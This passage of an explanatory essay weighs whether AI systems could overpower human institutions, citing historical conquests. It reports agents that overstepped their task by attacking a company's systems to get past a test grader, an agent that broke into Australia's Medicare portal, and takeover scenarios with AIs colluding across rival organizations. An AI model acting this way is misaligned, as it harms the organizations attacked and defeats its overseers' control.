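Of the messages that METR could classify, more than half shared information or ideas, more than a quarter were questions or requests, and only about one in twenty was mainly about coordinating work. Agents often immediately understood messages from other agents that look meaningless to an outsider, perhaps because they were copies of the same model working on similar tasks. Two agents also came up with the idea of a personal mailbox about five hours apart, apparently independently.

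Some agents became leaders. One with an unusually large budget took over another's notes and began assigning work to hundreds of others, who often passed parts of it on. It sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had at some point received work that originated with it. Other agents later took charge of the attack. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in, many after recognizing that it was outside their task and unethical. They reasoned that it would help the group, and they were generally inclined to help their peers. At least one judged the attack malicious and refused.

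The agents cooperated more than most groups of 1,200 strangers would in four days. Several ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, to learn something the others could use. Agents acting as recruiters looked for those with little budget left and sometimes put heavy pressure on them to volunteer.

Coordination still broke down regularly. The agents invented rules for asking others to wait or for vetoing an action, but one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal and then went ahead. Some overwrote work that others had asked them to leave alone. On July 13, one agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action nobody wanted. Some agents then began signing messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

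The agents also had a narrow reason to stay united, since each wanted to pass its own test and the others' discoveries helped it do so. A commenter on the blog Planned Obsolescence suggests that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their tasks and found communication useful. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which may also explain some of their helpfulness. The incident doesn't show that copies would stay united over months, or when one copy's success hurt another's chances.

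#### What the numbers achieved

METR thinks the agents together reached some results that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Some experiments required one agent to give up its run while another kept running and learned from the result. But METR also says it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. The agents hadn't found a general way past the grader by July 13, when the investigated period ended. Many of them, including the leaders of the attack, had all stopped at once early on July 12, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. Nobody knows what they would have achieved with more time.

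The investigators had six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove confidential details from their report. They relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they warn that these copies made mistakes and may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were.

The attack still supports part of the substitution argument. Hundreds of agents, with no human plan behind them, got deep into a well-known technology company's systems within about two days of finding a first way in. Large groups are well suited to breaking in because one success is easy to recognize and every member can use it at once. Deciding whether to break in was a different kind of problem, and the agents handled it badly. They attacked a company that probably had nothing they needed, to get around a check that didn't exist, when they already had the answers.

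## Can institutions keep up with opponents that are faster and more numerous?

The sixth premise of the substitution argument is that governments and companies can't match an AI's speed and numbers, even by using AI themselves. But an institution can think more slowly than its opponent and still win, because much of its power has little to do with thinking.

### What institutions have besides thinking

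A government can order a bank to freeze an account or a company to take down a website, and the bank or company will nearly always obey. Within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies froze roughly $300 billion that Russia's central bank held abroad. Russia had plenty of capable lawyers and economists, but their skill couldn't get the money back.

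Governments also have far more money than a new population of AIs would. The US government spends about $7 trillion a year, more than 200 times what it would cost to run a million agents all year at GPT-5's prices. Governments have police and armies too, while an AI in a data center would need people, robots or hacked weapons to use force.

Against an AI, control of the hardware may matter most. Every copy runs on chips, and most of the best chips are in large data centers that use too much electricity to hide easily. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. A government that couldn't out-argue a million copies could still cut the power to the data centers running them, if it knew which ones they were.

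Institutions also depend on trust, which takes years to earn but is easy to abuse by impersonating someone who already has it. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid thieves about $25 million after a video call in which the finance chief and other colleagues were deepfakes.

None of these powers works until someone notices a problem, works out who is behind it and decides to act.

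### How long institutions take to respond

Many institutional delays are deliberate. An American agency that wants to make a rule usually has to publish a draft, give the public a month or two to comment, and respond to the important objections. Company boards vote, courts hear both sides, and legislatures debate. These steps let people consent to decisions or block them, so an institution that dropped them to save time would lose some of the trust that makes people comply.

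Institutions can move quickly when they have decided in advance who may do what. On March 9, 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. Regulators closed the bank the next morning, and two days later they guaranteed all of its deposits. Congress had given them these powers decades earlier.

Institutions can also slow down a faster opponent. During the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, automated trading helped push American share prices down sharply within minutes. An automatic five-second pause in trading of a major futures contract stopped the fall, and prices then recovered. Regulators later required similar pauses for individual shares. Nobody had to think as fast as the trading programs, because the exchange could make them wait. But an institution can do this only where it controls the venue.

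#### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. This may have been the first time an AI agent hacked a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the access to June 18, but it was already early morning on June 19 in Canberra.

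The government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* used to reconstruct what happened. Dates below are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
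| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | Staff confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach only because it reviewed billions of earlier agent runs, and it then took another four weeks to tell anyone in Australia. Its email arrived at 2:42 a.m. in an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and reached the email almost 36 hours later. After the weekend, they began testing OpenAI's claim on Monday. They confirmed the flaw on Tuesday and shut the portal the same day.

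The agency therefore took 83 days to learn of the intrusion, and then five and a half days to respond. Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems hadn't detected it. OpenAI later admitted to an Australian inquiry that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

This was a mild test. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or kept its access, and the agency rated the impact as low, which partly explains the unhurried pace. The agent also wasn't trying to outmaneuver Australia. A hostile agent's operator wouldn't have sent an email, and the agent would have used those weeks to hide, copy more files or look for a way into other systems.

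Human hackers already exploit the same gap. The security company Mandiant reported that in 2024 intruders typically spent 11 days inside a network before the victim found out. Another security company, CrowdStrike, estimated that intruders that year needed an average of 48 minutes to get from the first computer to a second. Faster AI would let intruders spread sooner, but victims will detect them sooner only if defenders automate their own work.

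### What sheer volume does to an office

Numbers can strain an institution even when no single submission is clever. Suppose an office can answer μ letters a week and receives λ. If letters arrive at random, take varying amounts of time and go through one queue, the average time from arrival to answer is

1 / (μ − λ) weeks.

If an office can answer 100 letters a week and receives 80, each letter gets a reply in about two working hours. At 95 letters a reply takes a full working day, and at 99 it takes a working week. At 100 or more, the backlog grows until somebody intervenes. An opponent could therefore overwhelm a busy office with a fairly small amount of extra mail.

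Daniel Stenberg, who leads the free software project curl, has documented this problem. Billions of devices use curl to transfer data, but only seven people handled its security reports, and the project paid rewards for real flaws. In July 2025 Stenberg estimated that about a fifth of the year's reports were AI-written nonsense and that only about 5% of all reports had identified a real vulnerability. About two reports arrived each week. Each one occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours, so a report generated in a minute could take the team up to 12 hours of combined work.

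The curl project stopped paying rewards for bug reports at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive to submit junk. A few months later its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, reported that the junk had largely disappeared and that the team was receiving more and more good reports, nearly all written with AI help. The team still had too much to read, but the AI tools that had earlier swamped it with junk were now helping to find flaws it could fix, which made curl safer.

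In courts, the problem has been fabricated citations. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about such fabrications, which had grown to about 500 cases by November 2025. He said he was finding about two a week before the spring of 2025 and two or three a day by the autumn. These figures cover fabrications that a judge caught, so they don't measure how many filings AI wrote or whether courts have become slower.

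Judges mostly adapted by using powers they already had, including fines and referrals to disciplinary bodies. One federal judge in Texas began requiring lawyers to certify that a person had checked any AI-written text. A federal appeals court proposed a similar rule but dropped it in 2024, since lawyers are already responsible for whatever they sign. Fines and referrals deter lawyers, who can lose their licenses, but they are less of a deterrent to people who represent themselves and would have no effect on an AI filing under false names.

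Public comments are a clear case of using volume to influence a decision. When the Federal Communications Commission reconsidered its Internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them, and one college student had filed 7.7 million using simple software. The commission could cope because officials have to consider the arguments in comments rather than count them as votes. An official advisory body later recommended that agencies use software to group duplicate comments.

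Language models make that defense weaker because they can word every comment differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, submitted 1,001 comments written by an early model on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid program. They made up more than half of all comments, and people he tested couldn't tell them from human ones. He then asked officials to discard them. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in 2026 that more than 20,000 comments against proposed limits on gas heaters in Southern California had come through an AI-powered campaign service. The regional air quality board had rejected the limits by seven votes to five. Nobody has shown that the comments changed a vote, and the industry had also lobbied in other ways.

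All these bodies kept working by making it harder to submit something or by giving less weight to the number of submissions, but those measures also affect honest people. A researcher who depended on curl's rewards has lost them, and a citizen's letter may count for less if officials suspect that a machine wrote it. The worst of these floods came from individuals and interest groups who wanted a particular result. An opponent that wanted to paralyze several agencies at once, and could start new attacks as each one adapted, would be a harder test than any of them has faced.

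### When the other side has AI too

Barak and Edelman object to the usual picture of AIs fighting unaided humans, because people will have AI systems of their own. A rogue AI would have to overpower a future humanity that has AI engineers, analysts and security experts.

Barak and Edelman compare two companies. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AIs. Both can work at the same speed and with the same numbers on tasks that someone can check when they are finished, such as writing software or designing a bridge. The companies differ only in who sets the long-term strategy. Barak and Edelman think extra skill adds little over long horizons, so they expect neither company to gain much of an advantage in strategy.

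Barak and Edelman imagine a company whose human chief executive has an AI adviser, competing with a company run by an AI. The adviser has to explain how a decision would improve something the executive can measure, such as market share. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, so a person might be able to supervise a system that does far more work than they could. The AI running the rival company might pursue a strategy that nobody can evaluate until it has succeeded or failed, but Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would allow this.

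They also argue that safety research has concentrated on giving AIs good aims and neglected prevention and deterrence. With AI help, people could, for example, write far more software that is mathematically proven to do only what its designers intended. That would protect against human criminals as well as AIs. Deterring an AI that can copy itself elsewhere looks harder, though the people and companies that run AIs have plenty to lose.

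Barak and Edelman's own footnote on chess suggests the opposite. In the 1990s and 2000s, a person working with a chess program regularly beat programs playing alone. They know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human partner no longer adds anything. They would answer that business and politics are less predictable than chess, so human partners will stay useful there for longer.

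Humans have a better chance under the substitution argument than they do against chess engines, because the argument assumes that the AI's strategic judgment is only as good as a professional's. If both sides have equal judgment and use similar models, whoever has more chips, money and legal authority should usually win, and in most contests that will be the established institution.

If a person must approve each step, the AI-assisted side has to wait while the all-AI side keeps moving. The delay hardly matters in planning a factory, but it could be disastrous in a cyberattack. Defenders can let their AI act first and explain later, as banks already do with software that blocks suspicious card payments. The more they delegate, the closer they come to their opponent's speed, and the more they depend on their own AI doing what they want.

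### If the AIs on both sides cooperate

Karnofsky's reply rests on that dependence. He accepts that a balance of power among companies and governments answers many horror stories about AI. But if the AIs share goals that people don't, and are willing to work together, what matters is how many AIs there are and what resources they have, compared with humans, not who nominally owns them. For example, a human chief executive couldn't rely on AI advisers that were secretly cooperating with a rival company.

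He expects some early warnings but doubts people could stop a revolt in time, because revolts can start very quickly once they look winnable. In the meantime, the AIs would look for a safe base, which he calls an "AI headquarters". If human allies owned it on paper, the authorities would struggle to recognize it. Once the base had enough weapons or supporters, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

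The reply depends on AIs cooperating across organizations that are trying to beat one another, and Karnofsky assumes this instead of arguing for it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated without being told to, but they were mostly copies of one model working on similar tests inside one company. AIs working for rival governments would have different instructions and often different weights, and they would need a way to communicate that neither government noticed. If most institutions bought their AI from the same two or three developers, cooperation would be easier, and one hidden flaw in training could affect both sides. Institutions can reduce this risk by using models from different developers to check one another, although errors the models share make these checks less independent than they look.

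Critics of Karnofsky's scenario have focused on the steps after the AIs agree to cooperate. One argues that takeover stories wrongly assume intelligence is enough to produce weapons, which also require factories, raw materials, tests and skills that people learn only by building things. The aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about 12 years from the first cut of steel to entering service. A hidden headquarters would have to do such work without suppliers, inspectors or spies noticing. This objection is strong for new weapons but much weaker for malicious software, which needs no factory.

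The same critic doubts that an AI could command people. Napoleon and other conquerors won loyalty largely through personal presence and a record of success, while an AI would have to rely on messages, bribes and threats. If it used a human front man, it would depend on him. Governments could also freeze its accounts or blockade any territory it held. But an AI wouldn't need Napoleon's kind of loyalty from everyone. Ransomware gangs, for example, recruit partners online who work for a share of the profits and never meet the gang's leaders.

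Another critic points out that even a willing employer would struggle to organize a hundred million new workers within a year. This critic expects that by the time such systems exist, governments will be competing fiercely over AI and doing much of their research at secret, heavily defended sites. That competition would make it harder for AIs to cooperate across borders, but these government sites might give them the protected headquarters that Karnofsky thinks they would need.

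### Do institutions set the pace?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI affects the world only as fast as people and organizations put it to use. They distinguish four steps: researchers invent a new method, developers build products that use it, individuals and firms decide to adopt those products, and use spreads through society. Invention can speed up enormously without the later steps keeping pace.

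Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had done little to raise factory productivity. The gains came when owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organized workers. AI also spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous, partly because regulators require it and partly because systems fail in ways that tests didn't reveal. One tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of the clues it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

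In August 2024, 40% of American adults said they used generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown since then, but the argument doesn't depend on that figure. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, because many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, and it can't remove them by improving its own design. A better air traffic control program, for example, wouldn't by itself replace equipment that the authorities have failed to modernize for decades.

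If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, their argument weakens any version of the substitution argument in which AIs first earn their way to an economy as large as humanity's. Businesses and regulators would have to let the AIs in one sector at a time, and people could object at each stage. Their argument has less force where an AI needs nobody's permission. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, where they write that attackers can use a technology to do harm without waiting for organizations to adopt it. For example, OpenAI's agent broke into the portal of Australia's health service, which hadn't adopted the agent.

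Kapoor and Narayanan make a different argument about attacks. Software that searches programs for vulnerabilities has been better at it than any person for years, and anyone can download it. This helped attackers, but defenders ended up ahead because they could run the same tools with fuller access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan expect something similar with language models, though not automatically. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies defend themselves poorly and need help before attackers reach them. They call this approach resilience, meaning the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, and prefer it to restricting who may have powerful AI.

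They also concede that the American government is bad at building resilience, which requires legislators to provide money and many agencies to work together. Accumulated procedures and opportunities to block decisions have weakened the state's ability to act. Their solution for attacks therefore depends on the kind of institution whose slowness they had counted on as protection. In the Medicare case, Services Australia could have fixed its portal at any time, but it learned of the flaw from the company whose agent had used it.

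*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, accepts that AI's effects may come gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier inventions or put it safely under human control. Change could start slowly and then speed up, for example if AIs eventually do the adapting that people did when factories switched to electricity. Because dynamos couldn't redesign factories, the evidence from electricity can't settle whether this will happen.

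#### Can a small lead become decisive?

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, gives a reason to doubt that rivals will always keep the leader in check. He thinks that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If progress with AI is 10 to 100 times faster than it was during the Industrial Revolution, a lead of between three years and about four months would be worth as much as those 30 years.

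One project could build such a lead without out-inventing everyone else combined. Suppose the world publishes 100 inventions a year for anyone to use, while the leading project makes 12 that it keeps secret and its nearest rival makes 10. The leader makes only about a tenth of all inventions, but its lead over the rival grows by two every year. The gap would widen faster if each invention also sped up the next. Rivals would try to catch up by spying or hiring people away, but Kokotajlo expects both to continue at roughly human speed. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still tested its first bomb four years after the United States did.

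He gave the leading project at least a 30% chance of being able to take over the world, without claiming that this was probable or that the project would try. He argued that an alliance of everyone else against the leader would find AI research hard to share, because it depends on a few talented people working closely together.

Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that freely available models are at most a few months behind the best. That is about the shortest lead Kokotajlo considers, and it would be decisive only if progress ran about 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, in weapons and factories as well as software. Kokotajlo compares ships that had already been built, so his comparison leaves out the time between invention and use, where Kapoor and Narayanan think most of the delay occurs.

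### Small forces that toppled states

Kokotajlo also points to cases where a few people with ordinary human minds defeated much larger societies. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and within two and a half years the Aztec capital had fallen. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in front of his own army. Afonso de Albuquerque took the port of Goa for Portugal in 1510 and the port of Malacca in 1511, using little more than a thousand men at Malacca.

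Better weapons helped, but Kokotajlo doubts they were enough. He suspects that if Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors and gone home, they would not have conquered Mexico. He attributes the rest to political skill, which the invaders had gained from earlier conquests and their opponents had no chance to learn. The invaders quickly found out which groups resented their rulers and recruited those groups as allies. Most of the soldiers on Cortés's side at the siege of the Aztec capital were local people, many from the rival state of Tlaxcala. An invader can also win without perfect unity. The conquistadors fought one another, and Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him.

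The main objection is that disease explains much of the conquistadors' success. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed a large part of the population, including the new Aztec emperor, before the final siege. Several years before Pizarro arrived in Peru, an epidemic probably also killed Atahualpa's father, whose sons then fought a civil war over the throne. Kokotajlo answers that even if disease had cut a society's strength by 90%, the invaders would still have been vastly outnumbered. But a society that loses its rulers, officers and farmers within a few months can lose far more than a proportional share of its power, because too few people are left to give orders or bring in food. Kokotajlo's reply works better for Albuquerque, who had no help from new diseases in Asia. But Albuquerque captured ports rather than an empire, and his ships and guns were unusually good for that.

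At Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive of the British East India Company led about 3,000 men to victory over the ruler of Bengal, whose army numbered perhaps 50,000. Clive had secretly promised the throne to Mir Jafar, one of the enemy's commanders, who kept his troops out of the battle. The company soon controlled one of the richest regions in the world.

These examples show that outsiders with human-level judgment can sometimes topple a state, particularly one in crisis or with powerful members willing to betray it. They don't show that speed or numbers can do it, since the invaders were few and waited months for letters from home. The invaders also had political experience, an advantage the substitution argument doesn't rely on. An AI might have read about every conquest in history, but the governments it would face can read about them too. The famous cases are also the successful ones. In 1528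 Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, led about 300 men into Florida, and only four of them reached Mexico City, eight years later.

Institutions can learn if they survive the first attack. By 1536 Inca forces under Manco Inca were trapping Spanish cavalry in narrow valleys and crushing it with boulders, but the Spanish already held the capital and had many local allies. Japan had more warning. When American warships arrived in 1853 to demand trade, its rulers already knew how Britain had defeated China in the Opium War of 1839 to 1842. The government fell in 1868, but the Japanese leaders who replaced it built a modern army, navy and industry without losing the country to a foreign power.
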